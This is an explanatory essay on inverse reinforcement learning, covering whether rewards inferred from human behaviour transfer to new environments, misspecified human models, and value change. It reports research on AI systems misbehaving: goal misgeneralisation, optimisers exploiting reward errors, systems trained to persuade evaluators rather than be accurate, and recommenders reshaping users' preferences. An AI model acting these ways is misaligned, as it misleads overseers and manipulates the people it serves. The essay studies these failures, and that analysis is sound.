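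The explanation with zero reward, which attributes no values to the person, is even simpler. It needs little more than a program for the behaviour. No pair that fits the behaviour can be much shorter, because running a program for the pair also produces the behaviour, so the zero-reward explanation is always among the simplest.

Program length depends on the programming language, and someone could invent a language in which the sensible pair is a single symbol. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge this and restrict their claim to "reasonable" languages, in which it takes little code to negate a function or apply a planner to a reward. This restriction seems mild, because a language that made only the sensible pair short would need someone's judgement about the right answer written into it.

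They also claim that the sensible pair is more complex than the empty one, but their case for this is weaker because, as they acknowledge, it is mostly qualitative. They point out that a full account of human bias would need to include a great many details. In one experiment, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A critic could reply that if people have something like a planner and a reward, the shortest program for their behaviour may well compute it from those two parts. But that would only make the sensible pair about as short as the empty one, and the pair with the opposite reward would be about as short too.

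Changing the measure of simplicity doesn't seem to help much. Armstrong and Mindermann show that similar results hold if the measure includes a program's running time as well as its length. Another suggestion is to require the planner and the reward to be about equally complex. This would exclude the empty explanation, but if (p, R) meets the requirement, (−p, −R) will too.

### Assumptions that behaviour can't supply

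Armstrong and Mindermann think learning values may still be possible. People regularly judge one another's aims and mistakes, and they often agree. Since observation alone can't justify these judgements, people must share some assumptions about which aims are likely and what counts as reasonable behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions and hope that a few of them, together with enough data, would suffice. One method they mention starts with a planner that is rational apart from some noise and adjusts it to fit the behaviour of an agent with systematic biases. Few people would object to a presumption of rationality strong enough to exclude −R.

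Choosing between two explanations is harder when both are believable. *Data for IRL* describes a risk-averse person who picks the safer of two options even though the riskier one has a higher expected value. Suppose someone takes £40 rather than an even chance of £100 or nothing. They may value every pound equally and be too nervous about risk. Or the first £40 may be worth more to them than the next £60, in which case declining the gamble was the right decision. A program that manages their savings would accept such gambles under the first explanation and decline them under the second. Assuming that people are mostly rational doesn't determine whether caution is a mistake.

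People may not agree about such cases either. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study by Slovic and Tversky in which participants disagreed about the rational choice in a well-known puzzle about risk, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for one of the answers. A machine that relied on shared human judgement would get conflicting guidance, which might also depend on when people gave it.

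We could also look at how a person reaches a decision. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob, who has been betting confidently. Alice has a very strong hand and decides to call. She may want money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and have inferred from his confidence that his hand is better. The two rewards are exact opposites in this situation, but she calls either way. If we could see that her decision procedure estimates the odds from the cards and calls when she is likely to win, we would conclude that she wants money. But we would first need to know which part of the procedure represents her chance of winning. We could easily read that off a program with labelled variables, but not off a brain, so we would still need an assumption about what the parts mean.

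### Tea, coffee and an optimiser

A wrong human model can go unnoticed for a long time, because errors in the planner and the reward can cancel out and still predict the person's behaviour correctly. Reward transfer keeps the reward but replaces the person with an optimiser, so the errors no longer cancel.

Suppose that someone picks tea over coffee 80% of the time. A common human model is the softmax rule, also known as Boltzmann rationality:

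P(tea) = exp(b·r_tea) / [exp(b·r_tea) + exp(b·r_coffee)].

Here r_tea and r_coffee are the rewards for the two drinks, and b measures how rational the person is. If b is 0 they choose at random, and if b is very large they almost always choose the better drink. Picking tea 80% of the time means odds of 4 to 1, so

b(r_tea − r_coffee) = ln 4 ≈ 1.386.

The choices determine only this product, so the inferred gap between the rewards depends on the value of b that the observer assumes. Now the price of tea rises, which lowers its reward by 1 unit.

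| Assumed b | Inferred gap in favour of tea | Gap after the price rise | Recommended drink |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.386 | 0.386 | Tea |
| 2 | 0.693 | −0.307 | Coffee |

At the old price, both models predict the person's choices perfectly and recommend tea, so observing more choices at that price could not show which model is right. After the price rise, a machine with the wrong model recommends the wrong drink, and the person loses 0.307 units per cup if b is really 2, or 0.386 if b is really 1.

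More data would help here, unlike in the case of R and −R. At the new price, the person should still choose tea about 60% of the time if b is 1, but about 35% of the time if b is 2. An observer who watched them for a few weeks could probably tell which model was right. But a machine that chooses on the person's behalf as soon as the price changes has to rely on its assumption about b.

The example also depends on knowing the cost of tea in units of reward. If the learner had inferred the importance of money from the same person's choices, a wrong b would have rescaled the value of money along with everything else. Villin and colleagues note that, in their setting, an expert with an unexpected level of randomness behaves like an expert whose rewards are all scaled by the same factor. This factor doesn't affect a machine that only picks the best option, but it matters when someone combines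 the learned reward with a quantity from another source, such as a fixed safety penalty or another person's learned reward.

Both models also treat the cups of coffee as mistakes. If the person drinks coffee one day in five because they like variety, a machine that serves tea every day is wrong even at the old price.

### How much a small error matters

No human model will be perfect, so we need to know whether a nearly correct one is good enough. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, prove a pessimistic theorem and an optimistic one. Both concern a learner that picks the reward parameters θ that make the recorded actions most likely under its human model. Hong et al. measure the human model's error by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the model gives the right probability for every action and grows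 as its predictions get worse.

The pessimistic theorem applies to any environment with continuous actions. For any human model and any set of recorded actions, there is a possible person who differs from the model by an arbitrarily small divergence, but for whom the learner's inference is badly wrong. The squared error in θ is more than half the largest possible squared distance between two candidate rewards.

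In their illustration, a person chooses a number between 0 and 1, and θ determines whether high or low numbers are better. The learner assumes the person is noisily rational. That assumption is correct unless θ is below 0.001, when the person is enormously more likely than the learner expects to choose a number in one tiny interval. Suppose the recorded choice is 0.9, which falls in that interval. The learner infers that θ is close to 1, but a θ close to 0 best explains the choice. Because the interval is so small, the learner's model is almost exactly right about everything else.

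Hong and colleagues consider such a person unlikely, since the bias has to occur at exactly the recorded actions. Their optimistic theorem excludes sudden jumps of this kind. It requires both the person's behaviour and the model to be strongly log-concave in θ. Roughly, this means that if an action becomes less attractive as θ rises, it can't become more attractive again as θ rises further. Under this condition,

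expected squared error in θ ≤ (2/c) × KL divergence,

where the constant c measures how sharply the probabilities respond to θ, and the divergence is an average over the states that the person visits. Improving the human model then lowers the limit on the reward error in proportion.

The tea example satisfies this condition if we take the gap as θ and consider only gaps between 0.693 and 1.386. Suppose b is really 2 and the learner assumes 1. At the true gap of 0.693, the person chooses tea 80% of the time, while the learner's model predicts 67%. The divergence is

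0.8 ln(0.8/0.667) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.333) ≈ 0.044.

With c = 0.16, the theorem limits the squared error to about 0.55. The actual squared error is (1.386 − 0.693)² ≈ 0.48, which is within the limit and quite close to it. But this error is large enough to change the recommended drink. The theorem limits only the error in the reward, not the harm that error does after transfer. Hong and colleagues say they can't guarantee a limit on that harm without knowing something about the new environment, because some dynamics amplify small disagreements between rewards.

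They tested the theory in three grid worlds, where a demonstrator could stop at a nearby waypoint worth 1 point or continue past lava to a goal worth more. The learner had to infer the goal's value. Moves went astray 30% of the time. Some simulated demonstrators underestimated this risk, which made them too willing to head for the goal. Others were myopic, giving too little weight to later rewards, and so preferred the waypoint. The reward error increased with the divergence, but less than proportionally and without jumps.

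Another test used human data from Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The learner had to infer the pad's horizontal position from how people flew. Hong and colleagues recorded ten players and trained a single policy to imitate them. The players tended not to allow for gravity and often crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers then gave the learner different models of the human player: a nearly optimal pilot, the imitation policy, and mixtures of the two. The closer the model was to the imitation policy, the smaller the error in the inferred reward.

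This is encouraging, but it's an easy test of premise 4. The learner had to find only one number, and the theory assumes that unlimited knowledge of the person would determine the reward uniquely. The best human model in the series was also the same policy that stood in for the people, so it was correct by construction. Researchers who study human values can't ensure that one of their models is correct. Hong and colleagues warn that someone who relies on their limit when log-concavity fails could make catastrophically bad inferences without knowing it, and they give a simple navigation example where log-concavity fails.

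Skalse and Abate derive exact conditions on how a demonstrator can depart from each of the standard human models before the learner draws faulty conclusions about the reward. They also cite work by Freedman and colleagues on learners that are wrong about which options a person had, an error that can be catastrophic.

### When the reward transfers as well as the expert

Villin and colleagues give a limit on the loss after transfer for experts who aren't quite optimal. Besides terms for limited data and uninformative environments, this limit includes a term proportional to ε_mis, the most that the expert's behaviour loses in any training environment. Extra demonstrations don't reduce that term. The researchers say the learned reward transfers as well as the expert performs, apart from the usual estimation errors. If this were true of people in general, premise 4 would be reasonably well supported,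 because a machine might inherit human mistakes but wouldn't magnify them much.

Their result is compatible with the pessimistic theorem of Hong and colleagues because their result assumes much more about the expert. It requires a single reward, close to the true one, for which the learner's human model exactly predicts the expert's behaviour in every training environment. This covers a demonstrator who has slightly misunderstood the task, or one who is a little more random than the learner assumes, because either mistake works like a small change in the reward that stays the same across environments.

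The two rewards must also be very close, at most 1/R apart, where R depends on the length of an episode, the size of the features and the assumed level of randomness. With the settings from Villin and colleagues' experiments, R = 20 × 100 × 101 = 202,000, so the expert's reward could differ from the true one by at most about 0.000005, on a scale where the reward weights have a total length of up to 1. Larger errors may be harmless in practice, but the theorem doesn't cover them.

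Many human mistakes don't act like a fixed change in the reward. *Data for IRL* describes someone who takes a long route because they don't know about a shortcut. Suppose a walker in the yard has never noticed the left gate and uses the right one, for a return of 3 instead of 6. A learner that assumes the walker knows about both gates must infer that the right gate is worth at least 3 extra points to them, say 5. Then someone puts up a sign pointing to the left gate, and the walker starts using it, for a return of 6. A machine that maximises the learned reward still uses the right gate, because that reward counts the walker's mistake as a value and gives 3 + 5 = 8 points there. The machine's true return is still 3. No single reward can explain the walker's routes both before and after the sign, so the assumption made by Villin and colleagues doesn't hold.

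### Mistakes that reveal more than good decisions

An irrational person can be easier to learn from than a perfectly rational one, as Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) found in *Human irrationality*. They altered the standard equation for the value of a state, one part at a time. Changing how it weights future rewards produces a myopic person, while changing the probabilities produces an optimist or someone who overestimates their control over events. They then simulated each kind of person and gave the learner the correct model of that person.

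In small random environments, almost every bias, at some strength, made the person more informative than a rational demonstrator, given enough data. The exception was a model of how people perceive gains and losses. Optimism gave the best result.

A driving simulation shows why this can happen. A car has to merge into traffic, and the learner tries to work out which of four rewards the driver has, each giving a different weight to speed. A driver who plans seven steps ahead merges in much the same way under all four, so the learner finds out almost nothing. A driver who plans only three steps ahead goes off the road to overtake if speed matters enough to them, and otherwise merges normally. The learner's average score was equivalent to giving the true reward a probability of 25% for the driver who plans seven steps ahead, which is no better than chance, and 50% for the driver who plans three.

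The tea drinker's occasional coffee is informative too, because it shows how strong the preference for tea is, provided that the observer knows b.

That proviso is crucial. When Chan and colleagues had the learner use the standard noisy-rational model for a person who actually had a different bias, it often did worse than if it had ignored the behaviour and kept its initial beliefs. In one example, a myopic person goes to a small nearby reward because they don't plan far enough ahead to take account of a larger one, and the learner wrongly concludes that the larger reward can't be worth much more to them.

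These results don't contradict those of Hong and colleagues, although they look worse. The optimistic theorem allows a large reward error when the human model is far from the truth, and a strongly biased person may be very far from noisy rationality. Chan and colleagues also use a different measure, which scores the probability that the learner gives to the true reward and so penalises confident mistakes heavily.

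Chan and colleagues also found that an approximately correct model could be enough. In many cases, a learner that knew the type of bias but not its strength did much better than one that assumed noisy rationality. A learner that allowed for myopia but used the wrong formula for it also did better. This is probably the most encouraging result for premise 4, since psychologists are more likely to identify the kinds of mistake people make than to measure each one exactly. But every person in the study was simulated and had only one bias, whereas Chan and colleagues say real people have a mixture, including some nobody has discovered yet.

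### Learning the biases along with the values

Researchers have tried to put this into practice in two main ways. One is to write particular biases into the human model and infer from data which ones a person has. According to Armstrong and Mindermann, *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) infers a person's preferences together with biases such as myopic planning. Another of these biases is hyperbolic discounting, in which people are very impatient about short delays but much less so about distant ones. Someone with this bias might prefer £110 in 31 days to £100 in 30, but take £100 today rather than £110 tomorrow. A learner that assumes a constant discount rate can't explain both choices unless it adds some other difference between them. In 2018, Reddy and colleagues inferred people's mistaken beliefs about the dynamics from their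 behaviour, which, according to Hong and colleagues, made the inferred reward more accurate.

The other way is to learn the biases without listing them in advance. Shah and colleagues attempted this in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference* (2019), using demonstrations from many similar tasks. Hong and colleagues report that this proved difficult without prior knowledge of the biases. Chan and colleagues describe the benefit over assuming noisy rationality as "very limited" and say that Shah and colleagues blamed this on their neural network being more brittle than an exact planning method.

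If so, better networks might remove part of the difficulty, but not the part that Armstrong and Mindermann identified. Even perfect predictions of behaviour give no grounds for preferring R with a rational planner to −R with a perverse one. In the discussion below *Data for IRL*, the author suggested building in models of decision-making from cognitive psychology. A reader sceptical of IRL replied that both this and learning the biases jointly with the values seemed "really hard".

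Listing the biases explicitly lets people inspect and dispute the assumptions. It also fits the finding that knowing the type of bias is often enough. But someone has to write the list, and so decide which parts of a person's behaviour count as mistakes.

If a choice may rest on a false belief, we can tell the person what they were missing and see whether they choose differently. If the walker switches gates after reading the sign, their old route was due to ignorance. If they carry on as before, they may really like the right-hand gate. This test assumes that people's informed choices are a better guide to their values than their uninformed ones, which few would dispute. But the person who took the £40 already knew the odds, so we have no missing fact to give them that would show whether they made a mistake.

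## How far and in what ways the world changes

Even if researchers could allow for every human error and work out exactly what people have wanted so far, they would have learned it in the world as it was. Premise 5 is that future changes will resemble the ones researchers have tested. Its plausibility depends on the kind of change, and the table separates five kinds.

| What changes | Human example | Tests described so far |
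|---|---|---|
| The dynamics, over the same states | The local bus stops running, and a commuter cycles to the same job | The moved wall and disabled ant of Fu and colleagues; the runners of Gui and Doshi |
| The states people are in, which were rare or absent before | A family that has always lived on a tight budget inherits a fortune | The new starting points and distant targets of Szot and colleagues |
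| The kinds of object or concept in the world | A ventilator keeps a patient's heart beating after the brain has permanently stopped working | No transfer test |
| The world, because a strong optimiser exploits errors in the reward | A school that depends on exam results stops teaching whatever the exams leave out | No transfer test, though the agent stuck on a ladder in Montezuma's Revenge is an example |
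| People's values | Someone who lived for their career has a child and turns down a promotion | No transfer test |

Nearly all the good results concern new dynamics. ConTraIRL varied goals as well as dynamics, but it only recombined goals and dynamics that the learner had already encountered. One event can also bring several kinds of change. The inheritance immediately puts the family in unfamiliar states, and after a few years it may have changed what they want.

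### Measuring the size of a change

For changes in dynamics and unfamiliar states, theorists can say fairly precisely when a change is too large. Hao, van der Laan and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study a learner with expert demonstrations from a source environment and ordinary, non-expert records from a target environment. The two environments share their states, actions and reward by assumption. Let ρ(s, a) be the share of the source data in which the expert takes action a in state s. Let d(s, a) be the share of time that the best policy in the target spends on the same pair, with later steps counting for less. The coverage condition for their main method requires that, for some finite number κ and every s and a,

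d(s, a) / ρ(s, a) ≤ κ.

The source data must cover what the target policy visits. Suppose 1% of the recorded steps in the yard go through the right-hand gate. After the left gate closes, about 14% do, so the ratio there is about 14. If nobody had ever used the right-hand gate, the ratio would be infinite and the guarantee would no longer hold.

In the bound, the part of the squared error that comes from the demonstrations grows in proportion to ratios of this kind but shrinks only in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of records. If the ratios become ten times larger, the learner needs a hundred times as many records to keep that part of the bound the same.

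Hao and colleagues tested their method in a simulator of sepsis treatment with 128 states and 8 treatment combinations. They changed how patients respond but kept the same transitions possible, so the test falls under the first row of the table. Learning the reward and the new policy together, rather than learning the reward first, reduced the squared error in the estimated value of actions from 5.41 to 3.17. The shortfall in return fell only slightly, from 0.171 to 0.168.

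Good coverage doesn't guarantee that the learned reward is right. Many rewards fit the same demonstrations, so Hao and colleagues choose one by fixing the reward of a reference action in each state. In the simulator, the reference action was to give no treatment. The theorem assumes that this choice is correct. The data may also cover every state without varying two attributes separately. Villin and colleagues measure this problem with a term for unrevealed aspects of the reward.

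The ratio also depends on the state description. Planting flowers by the gate makes the ratio infinite if the description of the yard records flowers, but changes no ratio if it records only the walker's position. Coverage therefore can't reveal a change in something the description leaves out.

The direction of a change matters as well as its distance. *Broadening the training set for alignment*, an online post by a former neural-network researcher, illustrates this with a program that learns to recognise forks. If it has seen forks with three and five tines, a four-tined fork is new but lies between familiar cases. A six-tined fork is outside the range in only one respect. A wooden fork with two tines, seen from below through a glass table, is unfamiliar in several respects at once. Szot and colleagues' wider target cubes were like the six-tined fork, since only the target's position went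 beyond the demonstrations. A person's first encounter with a new technology may lie much further outside the training data.

### A reward that responded to the wrong feature

Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020), in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, examined what a reward model had learned. In their grid world, an agent earned 1 point for reaching a goal block and 0 otherwise. The block was in either the top left or the bottom right corner. A neural network trained on images of the grid before and after each step predicted the reward accurately.

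The correct rule checks whether the agent now covers a block that was visible before. The network had instead learned to output 0 if any goal block was visible after the step and 1 if none was. With a single block, the two rules give the same output because the agent hides the block by standing on it.

To confirm this, the researchers made images that wouldn't occur in training. With no goal block, the network's output was close to 1, though the correct reward was 0. With a second block, the output was close to 0 instead of 1 when the agent reached one of them. With many blocks, it was a large negative number.

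Michaud and colleagues then trained a policy on this learned reward in a grid with two goal blocks. It did almost as well as one trained on the true reward because, although the scores were wrong, reaching a block still scored slightly more than not reaching one. They also describe a change they didn't test. If the grid contained an object that removed all the goal blocks, an agent following the learned reward would go straight to it and get a true return of 0.

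Two Atari games gave similarly mixed results. In the submarine game Seaquest, the learned reward relied mainly on the score display. Its output became very noisy without the display, but a policy trained on it still earned 540 points, or 58% of what a policy trained on the true reward earned under the same conditions. With the display, the policy trained on the learned reward earned 712 points, or 41%. In Breakout, the learned reward followed the ball, and removing the score did not change its output. But policies trained on it earned only 39% as much as those trained on the true reward with the display, and 35% without it.

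A reward can therefore transfer by luck, so a single retraining test is limited evidence. These networks also had an easier task than IRL, because they learned from correct reward labels.

### Competent pursuit of the wrong goal

A policy can make the same kind of mistake even when it trains on the true reward. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) describe their experiments in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* as the first to demonstrate this. In the platform game CoinRun, they rewarded an agent for reaching a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level during training. When they moved the coin, the agent got past the obstacles as skilfully as before but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. They call it goal misgeneralisation when an agent stays capable in a new environment but appears to pursue a different reward from the intended one.

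In another test, an agent that had learned to find a yellow line in a maze had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89% of the attempts that counted. A third agent earned points for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so keys were always worth collecting. When the researchers reversed the proportions, the agent still tended to collect every key before opening the remaining chests.

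Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels made the agent much more likely to go for it in the test.

These results support reward transfer in one respect, because an agent retrained in the altered levels on the correct reward could learn to fetch the coin. But an IRL method would have to infer that reward from an expert, and an expert who always finds the coin at the right-hand end provides equal evidence for "reach the coin" and "reach the end". *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) calls this goal-environment ambiguity. Its example is a system trained on an engineer's labels, all of them correct. The system may learn to predict either the correct label or the label the engineer would give, and these differ only when the engineer makes a mistake.

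Later work has found some regularity in how agents generalise. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to fetch coloured shapes in mazes, some on one object and others on two in succession. They then offered each agent a choice between two objects in 276 pairings. They gave each object a score for each agent, and the scores predicted the agent's more frequent choice in about 90% of the pairs held back for checking.

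These agents therefore behaved fairly consistently in situations that their training hadn't covered, but they didn't always pursue the goal that training was meant to teach. They tended to follow shape rather than colour, unlike the agent that chose the yellow gem, and goals from the first stage of training often persisted after the second. More encouragingly, Brown and Young could predict many of these preferences from an agent's training history using a model with only a few parameters.

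*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) traces part of the problem to training for the highest average return. If the coin is away from the end in one level out of 1,000, an agent that ignores the coin loses almost nothing on average. But in that level its regret, the gap between its return and the best possible one, is large. The paper proves that goal misgeneralisation can occur when training approximately maximises the average but not when it minimises the worst expected regret. In grid worlds, methods based on regret were more robust, though they didn't always find the policy that minimises the worst expected regret. Someone must still supply a level where the two goals require different behaviour and score the agent there with the true reward.

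### Which failure does more harm

An agent can get a low return in a test because it is incompetent or because it has the wrong goal, but Langosco and colleagues think a wrong goal might be more dangerous. They argue that an incompetent agent can cause accidents, while a capable agent with the wrong goal can use its abilities to reach arbitrarily bad states.

Suppose a gardener waters a bed for ten minutes every evening. One machine copies this routine. Another has learned a reward for keeping a soil gauge on "moist" and plans its own watering. In a drought, ten minutes isn't enough, so the first machine lets some plants die while the second waters for longer and saves them. If the gauge sticks on "dry", the first machine still waters for ten minutes, but the second leaves the tap running all night and floods the cellar.

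The copied routine can do no more damage than ten minutes of water does. The planner considers every available plan, so the damage it can do depends on its equipment and on how its reward is wrong. But copying isn't always safer. A copied driving routine can kill someone on an icy road, and a policy that nobody retrains can keep its skill while pursuing the wrong goal, as the CoinRun agent did.

Greater capability normally makes failures through incompetence less common, but *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) points out that it can make failures caused by a wrong goal worse. If an agent plans with a biased reward, a more accurate model of the world lets it pursue the wrong goal more competently. In the garden example, a machine that also knew how to open the mains valve would cause a bigger flood.

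### When the optimiser finds the errors

The drought and the broken gauge were changes from outside the machine, but a strong optimiser can also cause changes itself, by steering the world towards situations that its reward scores too highly. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) cites a 2022 definition by Skalse and colleagues, under which a learned reward is hackable if it ranks some policy strictly above another that the true reward ranks strictly higher. Many imperfect rewards will meet this definition, so it matters how likely the optimiser is to find a policy that the learned reward wrongly ranks higher.

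Suppose a learned reward scores 999 of every 1,000 plans correctly but gives its highest score to the remaining one, which is disastrous. A machine that picks the highest-scoring of 10 random plans has about a 1% chance of choosing a disastrous one. With 1,000 plans the chance is 63%, and with 5,000 it is over 99%, even though the reward and the environment are the same. A successful test with a weak optimiser could therefore be poor evidence of what would happen with a stronger one.

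The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that the answers were correct, but did not make the systems more accurate. Convincing answers may well have been correct more often in the evaluators' earlier experience, but training for approval can weaken that connection.

### When old concepts no longer fit

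Before ventilators, a patient whose brain had permanently stopped working would soon stop breathing, and then their heart would stop. An observer could have watched doctors care for dying patients for a century without learning whether the heart or the brain mattered more in deciding that someone had died. Ventilators could keep the heart beating after the brain had permanently stopped working, so doctors and lawmakers had to decide whether patients in that state counted as dead.

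The doctors' case resembles the coin at the end of the level in CoinRun, except that CoinRun's designers knew they wanted the agent to reach the coin, while the doctors may not have had an answer to discover. If people haven't yet formed criteria for a new situation, even a perfect record of their past choices and a perfect human model may not determine what they value there.

Existing principles cover many unfamiliar cases. For example, people didn't need new criteria to condemn a murder committed with a new kind of weapon. The difficulty arises when principles conflict, or when a concept turns out to combine two things that can occur separately.

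A machine may face a similar problem when it replaces its model of the world. De Blanc (2011) calls this an ontological crisis in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*. Suppose a machine's goal is to keep a room at a certain temperature, and its model defines temperature by the movement of atoms. If the machine switches to a quantum model in which atoms are no longer basic objects, it isn't obvious how the goal applies.

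De Blanc proposes translating the new model back into the old one. U scores the states of the old model, and φ maps each new state to an old one or a mixture of old ones. The score of a new state s is then the average of U over φ(s). A program searches for φ and a mapping in the other direction that together make the two models match as closely as possible in what each action does and what the agent observes.

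In his example, an agent believes that a corridor has four squares and wants to stand at the right-hand end, but then discovers that there are five. The program matches the ends of the two corridors and splits the new middle square about equally between the two old inner squares. The right-hand end still scores 1 and the other squares score 0, as most people would expect.

Suppose the agent instead wanted to stand on the third square from the left, which in the old corridor was also the square next to the right-hand end. In the new corridor these are different squares, and de Blanc's mapping gives about 0.5 to the third from the left and 1 to the one beside the end. The designer might have meant either, and the structure of the corridors doesn't determine which. De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it isn't practical for large models. He suggests finding out how people reinterpret their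 own values, since they go through such crises too.

### When people's values change

A machine that tracks every change in the world can still be wrong if the person has changed. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) write the reward as R_θ, where θ describes the person's current preferences, beliefs and emotions. The machine's actions can affect θ as well as the state of the world.

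In the paper's main example, Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories. If a system shows him enough of them to make him a believer, he will want to see more. The first exposure scores −100 by his original reward, and each later one scores 100 by his new reward. The system's best policy depends on which reward it maximises.

| Reward the system maximises | Bob starts uninterested | Bob starts as a believer |
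|---|---|---|
| The one Bob has at the start | Never show conspiracy theories | Always show them |
| The one Bob has at each moment, over more than two steps | Always show them | Always show them |

Maximising his current reward at each moment gives the system a reason to change him. Maximising his initial reward instead avoids this if he starts uninterested, but if he starts as a believer, the system will keep him one, which Carroll and colleagues call reward lock-in. They suggest that learning a reward model first and optimising it afterwards can amount to maximising the initial reward. In their example, a therapy chatbot learns from a user who currently approves of unhealthy patterns of thought, and it keeps encouraging those patterns even if the user would otherwise have come to question them.

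Reward transfer has the same two stages, so better transfer can't solve this problem and may make lock-in more complete.

Including θ in the state would help a machine predict how Bob will change, but not decide which version of Bob it should serve. Carroll and colleagues call a situation normatively ambiguous if no policy is best under all the rewards that the person might come to have. They compared eight ways of choosing an objective and found flaws in all of them. Some led the machine to influence the person in unwanted ways, and others were so cautious that in many settings the machine could only do nothing. The researchers are cautiously optimistic, because people often help one another acceptably without settling the question.

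### Caution about unfamiliar outcomes

One response to all this is for a machine to recognise where its reward is unreliable. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, considered a robot whose designer expects it to cross grass and dirt, and so writes a reward that doesn't mention lava. Their method treats the written reward as evidence of what the designer wanted in the training environment. With w̃ for the written weights and w for the possible true ones, it assumes that

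P(w̃ | w) ∝ exp(β × expected true return of the behaviour that w̃ produces in training),

where β measures how good the designer is at writing rewards. Without lava in the training environment, every possible weight on lava leads to the same behaviour there, so the evidence can't rule any of them out. The robot then chooses a plan that does as well as possible under the worst of the rewards that remain plausible.

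The same reasoning applies to demonstrations. One version of the method treats the written reward as a set of demonstrations from the training environment.

In the simulated tests, this robot entered lava much less often than one that took the written reward literally. This held even when neither the reward nor the robot's sensors had a separate category for lava. The method did less well when a classifier first sorted the terrain into the three familiar types. It then had to both find a weighted sum of the raw observations that matched behaviour planned on the sorted terrain and work out how uncertain that reward was.

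The yard shows how caution can lower the return. The left gate is closed and the right-hand one opens onto a flower bed. Suppose the walker's records are compatible with a weight of −30, 0 or 5 for crossing the flowers. Going through the gate then gives a return of −27, 3 or 8, while staying on the near side gives −20. Staying has the better worst case, so the cautious machine doesn't cross. If the walker doesn't mind about the flowers, the machine gets 23 points less than it would have by crossing.

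Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a cautious robot will avoid a "giant pot of gold" as well as lava if both are new. The method also needs at least one candidate reward that reasonably approximates the true one. If the robot described terrain only by the red, green and blue values of its pixels, there might be no simple weighted sum of those values that did so. They found that the results depended on the baseline the robot compared its options with, and they expect the best baseline to vary with the situation.

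Anyone who gives this reply is no longer claiming that the old reward is valid in the new setting. At best, the machine detects that it lacks information about what people want there and avoids acting on a guess, which may prevent a disaster but doesn't provide the missing values.

### Continuing to learn from people

The next step is for the machine to ask. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect that follow-up questions to the designer will be essential, and *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes a procedure where the system asks the user about states where it is most uncertain. In the yard, the machine could find out in a few seconds whether the walker minds about the flowers.

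This is probably the most practical answer for everyday novelties. It also requires people to keep supplying new information, because their old behaviour didn't contain the answer. As in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's result about revising an incomplete reward, they have to do this before the machine has changed the world too much. The machine must also detect when it needs to ask. Michaud and colleagues' network gave confident but wrong scores when a second goal block appeared, so a machine that relied on those scores alone would have had no reason to ask.

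Asking people is harder when they have no settled view. Their answer may depend on how the machine frames the question, and a machine that optimizes for high approval has an incentive to choose the framing that makes people easiest to please. Carroll and colleagues find that a shorter planning horizon can remove some incentives to influence people but may create others.

A more careful approach would first find out how someone wants to make up their mind, for instance how long they need, whom they want to consult and which kinds of persuasion they object to. The machine would then learn from the conclusions they reached that way. This gives people some protection against manipulation, but they may also be wrong about what good deliberation requires, so the approach still needs a model of human error.

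### Training a machine to extend values

Developers could try to teach a machine how to extend human values to new cases instead of waiting for each case to arise. Researchers in this area call this value generalisation. People do it all the time. Someone who learns that a friend is allergic to nuts will check an unfamiliar cake for nuts without a separate rule for that cake.

*Broadening the training set for alignment* suggests one way to encourage this. Developers would train systems on a wider range of invented decisions, including whether to evade human control and what to do if a chain of reasoning seems to show that the system has a different goal. They would also vary details that shouldn't affect the answer. This is meant to reduce how often a system faces decisions far from anything in its training. CoinRun gives some support to this approach, since altering 2% of the levels in the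 right way had a large effect.

The post doesn't present the idea as a complete solution. It says that little research has tested the idea directly on alignment, and that training a system to accept a goal could backfire if the rest of its training points towards a different one. Developers also have to decide how the system should handle borderline cases before they can create training examples that show the right answer. For example, people might disagree about whether an object with two tines is a fork.

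Extending values also seems harder than revising a scientific theory. Chemists could abandon phlogiston, the substance they once thought burning things released, because better concepts predicted experiments more accurately. A machine meant to prevent suffering can't abandon the concept of suffering just because its new model of the world doesn't include it. It has to work out what counts as suffering in the new model, perhaps in creatures unlike any that people have met. If it gets this wrong, its predictions may be as accurate as before, so experiments may not reveal the mistake.

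Researchers working on value generalisation therefore accept that a reward learned from present behaviour won't transfer unchanged. They hope that the ability to extend it to new situations will transfer. None of the transfer experiments measured that ability, because the experimenters had already decided what the correct reward was in the new environment.

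## Checking a learned reward when the true one is unknown

Experimenters who write the true reward themselves can consult it at almost every stage of a transfer test, which is impossible for someone inferring human values from behaviour. Other checks on the learned reward are still possible, but a wrong reward can pass all of them.

### Three uses of a known reward

The most obvious use of a known true reward is to score what was learned. Fu and colleagues could tell that their learned reward did nearly as well as the true one in the altered maze because they measured both policies with the true reward. Research on values also relies on known rewards. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes learning a separate reward for each of several values and comparing it with the original in the simulation. Without the originals,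 nobody could have established that the match was worse in a firefighting scenario than in the other scenario, or that the learned rewards still reproduced the original preferences quite well.

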